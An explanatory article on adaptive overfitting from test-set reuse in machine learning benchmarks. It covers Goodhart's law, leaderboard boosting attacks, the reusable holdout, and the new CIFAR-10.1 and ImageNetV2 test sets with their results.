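# Why reused machine learning benchmarks show so little adaptive overfitting, and what that says about Goodhart's law

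## Background: test sets, reuse and Goodhart's law

A machine learning benchmark is a shared set of labelled examples, split into two parts, with a rule for scoring models. Researchers train their models on one part and rank them by how well they do on the other, called the test set or holdout. Since the 1980s, this has grown into the field's main way of finding out which ideas work. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), researchers now judge a new algorithm largely by whether it beats the best earlier score on a relevant benchmark.

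Statisticians have known for decades that a test set can give misleading scores to models chosen with its help. In practice, researchers reuse the same test set for years and let earlier scores guide what they try next, so scores could in theory keep rising while the models get no better at the task. This is called adaptive overfitting. When researchers built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two of the most heavily used image benchmarks, they found little sign of it. This result is puzzling given both statistical theory and Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it.

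### What a test score estimates

CIFAR-10 is a convenient example because it is small. It holds 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as airplane, frog and truck. The standard split puts 50,000 in the training set and 10,000 in the test set. A classifier is a function that takes a picture and returns one of the ten labels. Training adjusts the function's internal numbers to make its labels match the correct ones on the training pictures.

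High accuracy on the training pictures is very weak evidence that a model will classify new ones correctly. A lookup table that stored all 50,000 training answers would score perfectly on those pictures and be useless on new ones. The deep neural networks examined in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) usually reach 100% on the training set, so training accuracy can't be used to tell good networks from bad ones. Researchers therefore measure accuracy on a test set, which the training procedure never uses.

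Nobody cares about those 10,000 particular test pictures either. The quantity of interest is population accuracy, the model's expected accuracy on the whole distribution from which the test pictures came. Write D for that distribution, S for a test set of n examples from it, and f for the model. Then:

- population accuracy, A_D(f), is the probability that f gives the right label to a new example from D;
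- test accuracy, A_S(f), is the share of the n examples in S that f labels correctly.

The second estimates the first, much as a poll estimates the result of an election. If someone fixes f before looking at S, then f classifies each test picture correctly with probability A_D(f), independently of the others, and its average over 10,000 pictures will be close to that probability. The remaining difference, which is due to chance, is the sampling error. According to Recht and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval is about plus or minus 0.6 percentage points for a CIFAR-10 model with 90% accuracy, and about 0.3 for one with 97%.

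All of this assumes that f was fixed before testing. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that the holdout gives a valid estimate because the predictor is independent of the holdout data. Without this independence, the coin-toss argument no longer applies. At the extreme, a model that had memorized the test labels would score 100% whatever its population accuracy. In a milder case, a researcher tries two versions of a model and keeps the one with the higher test score. Part of the difference between the two scores is luck with those 10,000 pictures, so the winner's score tends to overstate its population accuracy.

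The main difficulty is that researchers choose models based on earlier test scores, not that they try many models. If a researcher lists the candidates beforehand, without reference to the test set, statisticians can easily correct for the length of the list, as Dwork and colleagues point out. The correction fails when each new candidate depends on how the previous ones scored, because the list is no longer fixed and a different test set would have led to different candidates.

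### How researchers use test sets

Textbooks have warned against reusing test sets for half a century. The chapter *Datasets*, from a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, collects some of these warnings. In 1973, *Pattern Classification and Scene Analysis* called the mistake "training on the testing data" and remarked that it often goes unnoticed until somebody obtains new test samples. The 2017 edition of *The Elements of Statistical Learning* recommends keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis.

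In practice, popular test sets often go through tens of thousands of evaluations, according to *Datasets*. Repeated testing is as old as shared benchmarks. In the late 1980s the American defence research agency DARPA began grading speech recognition projects on common datasets. The computational linguist Kenneth Ward Church recalled that researchers who had at first objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour.

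The CIFAR-10 test labels are public, so anyone can score a model on them as often as they like. ImageNet is a large database of web photographs, but the name usually refers to the data from one 2012 competition, with about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. The organizers kept the labels of the official test set hidden, but they also released a validation set of 50,000 labelled images. A validation set is normally used to tune a model before the final test. In most ImageNet papers, however, researchers both developed and scored their models on the validation images and skipped the official test, as *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) notes. When people talk about overfitting to the ImageNet test set, they generally mean those 50,000 images.

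Information from the test set gets into new models by two routes. Within a single project, researchers use it to tune hyperparameters, which are settings that training does not adjust, such as the number of layers or the size of each training step. The second route runs between projects and is harder to avoid. *Rip van Winkle's Razor, a Simple New Estimate for Adaptive Data Analysis* describes a careful researcher who never tunes on the test set but borrows design choices from published work. The earlier researchers presumably tried many models and published only the one that did best on that same test set, so even the careful researcher starts from a design chosen partly for its test set performance.

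### Adaptive overfitting and what it is easily confused with

Adaptive overfitting is false progress caused by choosing models in response to earlier scores on the same test set. Its size is the adaptivity gap, the amount by which reuse raises accuracy on the test set above population accuracy. If a model scores 95% on the reused test set, its population accuracy is 92%, and reuse causes the whole difference, the adaptivity gap is three percentage points.

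"Overfitting" usually means that a model does much better on its training set than on the test set. This can be a serious problem, but a test set that has not influenced the choice of model reveals it immediately. Adaptive overfitting makes the test set itself unreliable, which is why Recht and colleagues argue that it matters more.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, and it can occur without any feedback from scores. CIFAR-10 is a mild case. In 2018 Recht and colleagues compared its training and test sets by eye and found that about 800 of the 10,000 test images were near-duplicates of training images, typically showing the same object in the same pose with a different zoom or colour scale. Most models labelled between 99% and 100% of these correctly. The effect on overall accuracy is small because the duplicates make up only 8% of the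 test set. A model that would otherwise have labelled 90% of them correctly gains at most 0.8 percentage points, and Recht and colleagues estimated that the duplicates could explain at most one point. A model could gain this advantage on its first evaluation, before anyone had reacted to a score.

A change of distribution is harder to tell apart from adaptive overfitting, because accuracy falls on new data in both cases. Every dataset has peculiarities. CIFAR-10's pictures, for example, come from a larger collection filed under search keywords, and the most common keyword in the airplane class is "stealth bomber". A model would probably be less accurate on a new test set full of passenger jets, even if no one had tuned it on the old test set. This is a distribution gap, a change in accuracy that comes from the new test set's slightly different source.

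In Recht and colleagues' 2019 paper the total drop splits into parts. Let D′ be the distribution behind the new test set. In terms of accuracy, their identity reads:

old score − new score = (old score − A_D) + (A_D − A_D′) + (A_D′ − new score)

The first bracket contains the adaptivity gap plus any sampling error the old test set already had. The second is the distribution gap. The third is the sampling error of the new test set, which is small if the test set is large enough (at most about one point either way for 10,000 images, at 95% confidence). Nobody can observe A_D or A_D′, so when a single model's accuracy drops, we can't tell which bracket the drop came from.

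### Goodhart's law, weak and strong

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, Charles Goodhart proposed that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularized the familiar version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits this reformulation to Keith Hoskin in 1996.

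Test scores look like an obvious case of Goodhart's law. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) lists the law among critics' usual complaints about benchmarks. But "ceases to be a good measure" could mean two very different things, either that the measure stops being informative or that optimizing for it does damage.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses a simple model to distinguish a weak from a strong Goodhart's law. People want a target G but optimize a proxy M, which differs from G by a discrepancy ξ, so that M = G + ξ. M and G may be well correlated over the whole range of options, but optimizing keeps only the options with the highest M, where the correlation can be different. The law is weak if the correlation among those options is near zero, so that pushing M higher doesn't help G, and strong if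 it is negative, so that pushing M higher harms G. In this model, which one occurs depends on how often ξ takes extreme values. Majka and El-Mhamdi later refined the scheme into four outcomes.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang mention citation counts, which are often used as a proxy for how good a scientist is. If the Goodhart effect is weak, scientists above some count would all be about equally good, and extra citations would reflect only skill at collecting them. If it is strong, scientists with the highest counts would be worse than those a little below them, perhaps because they spent time collecting citations that they would have spent on research.

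This model of Goodhart's law applies directly to benchmarks. The proxy is accuracy on the reused test set and the target is population accuracy, so the discrepancy is the adaptivity gap plus sampling error. Further gains on the test set no longer improve population accuracy under a weak Goodhart effect, and reduce it under a strong one. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, describes the weak effect in machine learning competitions, where a team's score on the public leaderboard can keep improving while the model's true performance does not. He adds that unreliable leaderboards were widely observed.

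### Reading the plot of old scores against new ones

Population accuracy can't be measured directly, but a fresh test set that wasn't used to choose any of the models gives an unbiased estimate of it, provided the set comes from the same distribution. Papers on this subject usually plot each model as a point, with accuracy on the old test set on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the fresh one on the vertical axis. Here are three invented models, which score 90%, 93% and 96% on the old test set, and three ways their fresh scores might turn out.

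| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old test set | 90 | 93 | 96 |
| Fresh test set, real progress | 84 | 87 | 90 |
| Fresh test set, weak Goodhart effect | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| Fresh test set, strong Goodhart effect | 84 | 82 | 79 |

Model 1 loses six points in every row, so the cases have to be told apart by the slope of the line through all three models. If the line rises, models that improved on the old test set also improved on the fresh one. A flat line indicates a weak Goodhart effect, and a falling line indicates a strong one. Recht and colleagues describe these last two cases as the extreme form of adaptive overfitting, in which population accuracy levels off or even decreases while test scores rise.

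This reading rests on their stated assumption that any adaptivity gap should be larger for later and higher-scoring models, because those models have been through more rounds of tuning on the old test set. The gap should therefore grow towards the right of the plot and bend the line down. A slope of one half would be an intermediate case. If the distribution gap were the same for every model, half of each point gained on the old test set would be real and half would come from adaptive overfitting. The target would still be improving, so this is not even a weak Goodhart effect.

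The plot can't rule out all adaptive overfitting. If reuse had inflated every model's score by three points, the line would sit three points lower with the same slope, and Recht and colleagues concede that their experiment does not exclude this. The distribution gap might also differ between models. If better models lost less accuracy on unfamiliar pictures, the line would be steeper, which could hide some adaptive overfitting. The right-hand end of the line deserves the most attention, because in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's model the target may rise with the proxy for a long way before it flattens or falls. But a fresh test set of 2,000 images, with a margin of error of about one point either way, is too small to tell us much about top models whose old scores differ by a few tenths of a point.

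Every model scored lower on the fresh test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet than on the originals, but models that did better on the originals also tended to do better on the fresh sets. The line relating the two scores had a slope above one, so each extra point of accuracy on an original test set corresponded, on average, to more than one point on the fresh set. Why did the improvements carry over after researchers had spent years choosing models by their scores on the same images? Does the explanation apply to other proxies, or does it depend on something specific to test sets, which are random samples of what they stand in for?

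## How repeated use of a test set can produce false progress

How much reuse can inflate a score depends on what researchers do with the scores they see. If they only pick the best of many models, the winner's score will be slightly too high because of luck. If they also use the scores to build new models, they can in principle raise test accuracy by tens of points while population accuracy stays the same.

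### Picking the best of many models

Suppose 1,000 groups each train a model without looking at the test set, and every model has a population accuracy of exactly 90%. Each group scores its model once on the same 10,000 test pictures. The standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000) = 0.003,

or 0.3 percentage points. Most of the models will score between 89.4% and 90.6%, but the luckiest of the 1,000 will do better than that.

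For a normal distribution, the chance of landing more than z standard errors above the mean is at most about e^(−z²/2). This equals 1/k at z = √(2 ln k), so among k independent models we should expect at most about one to land beyond that point. The same expression is an upper limit on the winner's average gain from luck, measured in standard errors. For k = 1,000, the limit is 3.7 and the actual average is 3.2, which is about 1 point. The gain grows very slowly, from about 0.75 points for the best of 100 models to 1.5 for the best of a million. It is smaller if the models tend to get the same pictures wrong, because then chance tends to raise or lower their scores together.

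Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a paper about competition leaderboards, start from a standard guarantee that covers any list of models, whatever their accuracy and however similar they are. If someone fixes k models before seeing the test set, the probability that at least one score misses its model's population accuracy by more than ε is at most

2k · e^(−2ε²n).

With 10,000 test examples and 1,000 models, we can be 95% sure that every score is within 2.3 points of its true value. With a million models, the margin is only 3.0 points. To keep the margin fixed, the test set needs to grow only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of models.

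Picking a winner this way doesn't lower population accuracy either. The winner in the example is still at 90%, the same as the models it beat.

### Building a model out of the scores

The guarantee fails once someone uses the scores to design the next model. Blum and Hardt demonstrate this with a "boosting attack" that requires no knowledge of the task at all. Take a test with two classes and 10,000 hidden labels. A slightly strengthened version of the attack goes like this:

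1. Toss coins to write down 1,000 random lists of 10,000 labels.
2. Submit each list and note its score.
3. Reverse every label in each list that scored below 50%, so that a list with 49.6% correct becomes one with 50.4% correct.
4. For each test example, take a majority vote of the 1,000 lists, and submit the result.

The vote scores about 60% on the test set and 50% on fresh data. The best single list scores only about 51.6%. (Blum and Hardt throw away the lists that score below half instead of reversing them, which would give about 57% here.)

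The 60% comes from adding up many small chance advantages. The score of a random list has a standard error of 1/(2√n), which is 0.5 points for n = 10,000. After step 3, every list scores at least 50%, and the lists exceed 50% by an average of √(2/π) ≈ 0.8 standard errors, the mean distance of a normal variable from its centre. This average advantage, δ, is about 0.4/√n, or 0.4 points. Each list is now like a voter who is right about any given test example with probability 50.4%, and the voters are independent because the coin tosses were.

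Among k such voters, the number of correct votes exceeds k/2 by δk on average, with a standard deviation of about √k/2. The vote's advantage, measured in standard deviations, is therefore

z = δk / (√k/2) = 2δ√k ≈ 0.8 √(k/n).

For k = 1,000 and n = 10,000, z is 0.25. A standard normal variable lies above −0.25 about 60% of the time, so the majority vote is right on about 60% of the test examples. On any other examples the vote is still a random guess, because the coin tosses contain no information about them.

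| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Majority vote | Vote on fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.3% | 53% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 51.6% | 60% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 79% | 50% |

The vote uses the information about the hidden labels in all 1,000 scores, whereas picking the best list ignores the information in the other 999. The vote also needs very little adaptivity, because the attacker can write all 1,000 lists in advance and only the final submission depends on the scores.

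Blum and Hardt simulated their version with 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 determined the score. They imitated the public leaderboard of Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, including its rounding of scores to five decimal places. The leaderboard score improved steadily with the number of submissions, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed near 50%. The attacker didn't need to know which labels counted towards the score. Rounding is a weak defence because it only starts to hide the differences that the attack exploits when it is about as coarse as 1/√n for n scored labels, or 1.6 percentage points for 4,000.

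In terms of Goodhart's law, this is a weak effect. The proxy rises from 50% towards 80% in the table, while the target stays the same.

### Similar mistakes in ordinary analysis

An analyst who would never submit coin tosses can still make much the same mistake by following a common recipe. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues showed this with synthetic data in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 attributes of random noise, and labelled the examples by coin toss. Half formed the training set and half the holdout. Their simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training set, kept those whose correlation in the holdout was also large enough and had the same sign, and combined them into a simple classifier.

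With 500 attributes selected, the classifier scored over 63% on the holdout, although no classifier can beat 50% on such data. Checking attributes against the holdout, which seems like good practice, selects some that fit those 10,000 examples by chance. The classifier then combines these chance fits, just as the majority vote does.

The target can also get worse. In *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) used brain scans of 628 people from an Alzheimer's study to predict each person's score on a test of mental function. They divided the people into three roughly equal sets, one for training, one for the public leaderboard and one for final scoring. They then shuffled the cognitive scores within each set so that the scans could not predict them.

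Their attacker fitted a separate model to each of 300 scan measurements, submitted all 300 models, and ranked the measurements by their models' leaderboard results. It then trained a single regression on the highest-ranked ones. As the number of selected measurements rose from 1 to 30, the error fell on the public leaderboard and rose on the final set. This is a strong Goodhart effect, at least on a small test set with nothing real to learn. Chaibub Neto and colleagues found a similar but less extreme pattern when they left the scores unshuffled.

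In this experiment, fitting a model with up to 30 useless measurements to data from about 210 people makes its predictions for new people noisier. This is ordinary overfitting to the training set. Test data that had not been used to choose the measurements would have revealed it, but the attacker chose them by their leaderboard scores, so the leaderboard showed an improvement.

### How large the test set has to be

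For small z, the boosting attack inflates the test score by about 0.32 √(k/n). To keep the inflation constant, n has to grow in proportion to k, which is much faster than log k. With 1,000 random lists, keeping the inflation to one point takes about a million labels. If the 1,000 models were fixed in advance, about 53,000 labels would be enough to keep every score within one point of the truth, with 95% confidence. With a million, the attack would require about a billion labels to keep the inflation to one point, while models fixed in advance would need about 88,000.

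Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, studied this problem in general form. In their setting, an analyst asks a series of questions about averages over a population, such as the accuracy of a model, and may choose each question after seeing the earlier answers. They observed that if the answers are plain averages over the sample, the required sample size must grow linearly with the number of questions, k. They proved that adding random noise to every answer reduces this growth to roughly √k, apart from logarithmic factors.

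The organizer can limit this inflation by adding noise to the reported scores. The boosting attack depends on knowing which lists scored slightly above 50% and which slightly below. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the attacker will often reverse the wrong lists, and the score of the majority vote of 1,000 lists falls from 60% to about 53%. When the noise is larger than the sampling error, the inflation depends on √k/n instead of √(k/n), so the test set only has to grow as √k to keep the inflation constant.

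The proof for arbitrary questions relies on differential privacy, a definition from research on confidential data. An algorithm is differentially private if changing any single record barely affects the probability of any output. An analyst who sees only such outputs can learn about the population but very little about the particular examples in the sample. This limits overfitting, which depends on details of those examples.

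Dwork and colleagues came close to getting back to log k with an algorithm whose required sample size grows only as a power of log k, but its running time is exponential in the number of dimensions of the data. Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, showed that no efficient algorithm can match that sample size if a standard assumption from cryptography holds. Under that assumption, no efficient algorithm can accurately answer slightly more than n³ adaptively chosen questions from a sample of n examples.

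Their proof constructs an analyst who recovers the hidden sample one example at a time. The questions come from a fingerprinting code, a tool that film distributors could use to mark each buyer's copy and trace a pirated one. Accurate answers reveal which examples the algorithm holds, much as the marks in a pirated copy reveal its buyer. The analyst needs about n² questions to identify one example, so about n³ to identify nearly all of them. The analyst can then easily ask a question for which the sample gives the wrong answer.

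Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, used a shorter code to reduce the number of questions to about n². Answering k arbitrary adaptive questions therefore requires a sample of at least about √k, so simply adding noise is close to the best any efficient algorithm can do.

### The reusable holdout

An organizer who doesn't need to answer every question in full can do better. In their 2015 paper, Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout that reveals something only when the analyst has gone wrong. The analyst has free access to the training set but can reach the holdout only through an algorithm called Thresholdout, which handles each question as follows:

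1. It computes the average in question, such as a model's accuracy, on both the training set and the holdout.
2. If the two averages differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

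With a holdout of n examples, the number of questions can be exponential in n, as long as the analyst overfits to the training set at most about n² times. This doesn't contradict the hardness results, because the kind of analyst Hardt and Ullman imagine would reach that limit.

When Dwork and colleagues repeated the random-attribute experiment with Thresholdout, the reported accuracy no longer exceeded the true accuracy by more than the algorithm's tolerance of about four points. In a second experiment, they gave 20 of the attributes a weak relation to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier. But they used less noise than their proof requires, so the formal guarantee doesn't cover these runs.

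Thresholdout would be awkward to use with modern image classifiers. If a network scores 100% on its training pictures and 93% on the holdout, the gap exceeds a four-point threshold, so every evaluation of such a network would use up some of the budget. An organizer could avoid this by comparing the holdout with a second set of unseen examples, which the theorem allows. Researchers used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet without any such protection, so Thresholdout can't explain why they overfitted so little.

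### Why worst cases are a poor forecast

These results describe the most damaging sequence of questions anyone could ask, and they don't predict what ordinary researchers do. The boosting attacker submits random labels only to see what the scores reveal, whereas researchers submit models they hope are good. The attacker in the hardness proofs is even less realistic because, as Dwork and colleagues point out, this attacker knows the true distribution of the data and so wouldn't need a test set.

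A good starting model also changes what an attack can achieve. Suppose a classifier labels 8,000 of 10,000 test pictures correctly and guesses between two labels on the other 2,000, getting half of them right. Its accuracy is 90%. An attacker who could identify the 2,000 doubtful pictures could aim 1,000 queries only at those. The formula then gives z = 0.8 √(1,000/2,000) = 0.56, which corresponds to 71% accuracy on the doubtful pictures and about 94% overall. A four-point gain would be large on a mature benchmark, but achieving it this way would take a deliberate attack.

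Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, tried such attacks on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They used the predictions of a standard model with about 75% accuracy to narrow down the possible labels for each image. Their best attack overfitted by about 3% with 5,000 queries. On a two-class test with random labels, the same ratio of queries to examples would give ten points. One reason for the difference is that ImageNet has 1,000 classes. Feldman and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the number of queries needed for a given inflation grows at least in proportion to the number of classes, and even a good model leaves several plausible labels for many images. They also suspect that well-meaning researchers are unlikely to stumble on attacks this sophisticated. They argue that the holdout method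 would be much less useful than it is if the pessimistic bound described normal practice.

In 2014 Dwork and colleagues cited Kaggle as "clear evidence" that reuse leads to overfitting, because scores on the public leaderboard were often better than the final scores. A year later Blum and Hardt examined the submission files from one Kaggle competition, on predicting the quality of photographs, with 200 teams, 1,785 usable submissions and a public leaderboard based on 3,600 examples. The 50 leading submissions did slightly worse on the public leaderboard than on the private one, which is the opposite of overfitting, and the difference was within the range of chance. This competition may not have been typical, because Blum and Hardt had picked it as a difficult test for their Ladder algorithm, which reports a new score only if it clearly beats the previous best, and they noted that little overfitting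 had occurred in it.

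## New test sets for CIFAR-10, ImageNet and question answering

The best check on a reused test set would be a second set that the original team drew from the same pool of images and kept hidden for several years. Recht and colleagues knew of no such set for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, so they repeated the original teams' steps as closely as they could and released the resulting test sets as CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2. Existing models can't have adapted to these images, because nobody had scored a model on them before.

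### Collecting the new pictures

CIFAR-10 is a cleaned-up sample of Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures. The makers of Tiny Images typed about 75,000 nouns into search engines and filed each picture under the keyword they had used to find it. Every CIFAR-10 picture has an exact copy in Tiny Images, so Recht and colleagues could look up its keyword. They listed the 25 most common keywords in each class, which together cover more than 95% of CIFAR-10, and searched for unused pictures under the same keywords. The proportion of each keyword matters because, for example, fire trucks are mostly red and look quite different from dump trucks.

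When CIFAR-10 was made, paid students picked the pictures and researchers checked them. For the new test set, two authors took over these roles. For each keyword, the first looked through the existing CIFAR-10 pictures, then chose new ones from the remaining pictures for that keyword, following the students' instruction sheet. The second reviewed the roughly 9,000 candidates and removed any that were unclear or broke the rules. They then drew about 2,000 pictures at random, keeping each keyword's share the same as in CIFAR-10, and replaced any near-duplicates of one another or of the original pictures. A larger set would have narrowed the margin of error, but it might also have forced them to accept more doubtful pictures.

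For ImageNet, they modelled their new test set on the 50,000-picture validation set, which comes almost entirely from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They searched Flickr for each of the 1,000 classes, mostly among photographs from the year after the 2012 ImageNet release, since the ImageNet team might already have taken the good earlier ones. They sorted the results by upload date rather than relevance, because Flickr's relevance ranking may rely on models trained on ImageNet and would then favour pictures that are easy for such models to classify. The searches produced 208,145 candidates.

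Many of these pictures didn't show the right object. Like the ImageNet team, Recht and colleagues paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to sort them. Each worker saw a grid of 48 pictures and ticked those that contained the named object. At least ten workers judged each picture, and its selection frequency is the share who ticked it. Pictures of African elephants usually scored between 0.8 and 1.0. Pictures of nails scored lower because workers often confused the fastener with fingernails.

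The grids also contained some of the original validation pictures, so the same workers judged old and new ones. For each class, the researchers sorted the old pictures into five bins by selection frequency, then drew ten new pictures in the same proportions. The new pictures had an average selection frequency of 0.73, close to the 0.71 of the old ones. The researchers then inspected all 10,000 pictures and replaced mistakes and near-duplicates, which took 33 rounds. They ran no models on either new test set until it was finished.

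### Lower scores in almost the same order

Recht and colleagues tested 34 models on CIFAR-10 and 67 on ImageNet, ranging from methods that predate deep networks to the best models of 2018. Every model did worse on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by about 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

| Benchmark | Model | Original set | New set | Drop | Rank, original → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
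| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 | 1 → 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9 | 89.7 | 6.2 | 16 → 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 | 23 → 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (smallest version) | 83.3 | 67.9 | 15.4 | 34 → 34 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 1 → 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5 | 72.2 | 10.3 | 4 → 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 21 → 21 |
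| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 64 → 64 |

These drops in accuracy are large. On ImageNet, researchers also report top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the correct label is among the model's five best guesses. The best model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, close to the 89% scored by the winner of the 2013 ImageNet competition.

The ranking hardly changed, however. No CIFAR-10 model moved more than four places. The four best ImageNet models did swap places, but their scores on the old set lay within half a point of one another, and on the new set within about a tenth. A straight line fits the results well:

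- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7
- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

The 95% confidence intervals for the slopes are 1.63 to 1.76 and 1.07 to 1.19.

Each drop is the sum of an adaptivity gap, a distribution gap and sampling error. Sampling error is too small to matter much here. With 10,000 new pictures, even a 99.99% confidence interval extends at most two points either way, and a 95% interval for the 2,000 new CIFAR-10 pictures extends about 1.2 points either way.

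If adaptive overfitting had caused the drops, the newest and highest-scoring models should have lost the most, because they had been tuned the most on the old test set. Further gains on the old set should then have brought smaller and smaller gains on the new one.

On CIFAR-10, accuracy dropped most for random features, a simple method from before convolutional networks became dominant, and least for the newest and best model. Its lead over ResNet-110 grew from 4.9 points on the old test set to 10.3 on the new one. Gains among the top models also carried over in full to the new sets. Between the CIFAR-10 model in eighth place and the one in first, accuracy rose by 1.4 points on the old set and 4.1 on the new. On ImageNet, the last gain on the old set, from SENet to PNASNet, was 1.6 points, and the matching gain on the new set was 1.7.

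Even small refinements to training raised accuracy on the new test set. In their 2018 paper, Recht and colleagues looked at Cutout, which blanks out a random square of each training picture. Adding it to one strong network raised accuracy by only 0.1 points on the old CIFAR-10 test set but by about 1.5 on the new one. The 1.5-point gain amounts to only about 30 of the 2,000 new pictures, so its exact size means little, but Cutout also helped a second network more on the new pictures than on the old.

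Recht and colleagues suggest that reuse may have done so little harm because researchers make limited use of the scores they see, or because they try few models, which are similar to each other. They found little evidence to favour either explanation.

### Whether better models really lost less

Recht and colleagues took the slopes above one to mean that models became more robust as they became more accurate. This conclusion depends on how one measures accuracy. From AlexNet to PNASNet, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 26.4 points on the old set and 28.2 on the new, which is a slope of 1.07. But a one-point gain removes a larger share of a model's errors when its accuracy is already high. Going from 98% to 99% halves the errors, while going from 50% to 51% cuts them by only 2%.

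On CIFAR-10, the best model lost fewer percentage points of accuracy than the weakest random-features model, but its errors increased by a larger factor. The best model made 2.8 times as many errors on the new pictures as on the old ones (4.5% against 1.6%), and the weakest made 1.9 times as many (32.1% against 16.7%).

A common compromise is the probit scale, which replaces each accuracy with the value that has that share of a standard normal distribution below it, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain. Recht and colleagues found that a straight line fits the ImageNet results better on this scale, especially when they included some much weaker models from before deep learning.

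On the probit scale, AlexNet's accuracy falls from 0.16 on the old test set to −0.15 on the new one, and PNASNet's falls from 0.95 to 0.59. PNASNet therefore leads AlexNet by 0.79 on the old set and 0.74 on the new, which gives a slope of about 0.94. The same calculation for the weakest and strongest CIFAR-10 models lowers the slope from 1.8 to about 1.04. Both slopes are imprecise because each is based on two models, but neither is clearly above one any longer.

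The choice of scale can't affect the other two findings. The probit scale keeps accuracies in the same order, so the ranking of models stays the same. A plateau would show up on either scale, because models with equal accuracy on the new pictures also have equal probit values.

The slope of 0.94 could reflect a little adaptive overfitting. If PNASNet had lost exactly as much as AlexNet on the probit scale, it would have scored 73.7% on the new pictures instead of 72.2%. Even if overfitting caused that whole shortfall, it would account for only 1.5 points, compared with a real gain of 28 points since AlexNet. The shortfall could also come from the margin of error, which is about one point on each of the two new scores, or from a slightly different mix of easy and hard pictures.

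### A model of skill and difficulty

Recht and colleagues propose a simple model to explain why the results of such different classifiers fall on a line. In this model, there is no overfitting and the new pictures are just harder.

We can assign each picture a difficulty τ and each model a skill s. The model labels the picture correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ(x) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of x. A model whose skill equals the picture's difficulty is right half the time. We assume that the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

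To find the model's accuracy on the whole set, let Z be a standard normal variable that is independent of τ. Then Φ(s − τ) is the probability that Z is less than s − τ, or equivalently that Z + τ is less than s. The sum Z + τ is itself normal, with mean μ and variance σ² + 1. The model's accuracy is therefore

Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) ),

and on the probit scale it is simply z = (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1).

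Now take two test sets, with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. The skill s is the same for both, so we can solve the first equation for s and substitute it into the second:

z₂ = u·z₁ + v, with u = √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1) and v = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1).

This is a straight line on the probit scale. If the new pictures are harder on average, v is negative and every model's accuracy drops. If their difficulty is also more spread out, u is below one, which would produce a slope such as 0.94 without any overfitting. The ranking stays the same because u is always positive.

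With u = 1 and v = −0.34, values chosen by eye, the formula comes within about a point of the ImageNet results over a wide range. Fisher vectors, which appear in the table below, are a method from before deep learning.

| Model | Original set | New set, predicted | New set, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 23.5 | 24.1 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 43.0 | 44.0 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 62.2 | 61.9 |
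| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.1 | 67.0 |
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.9 | 72.2 |

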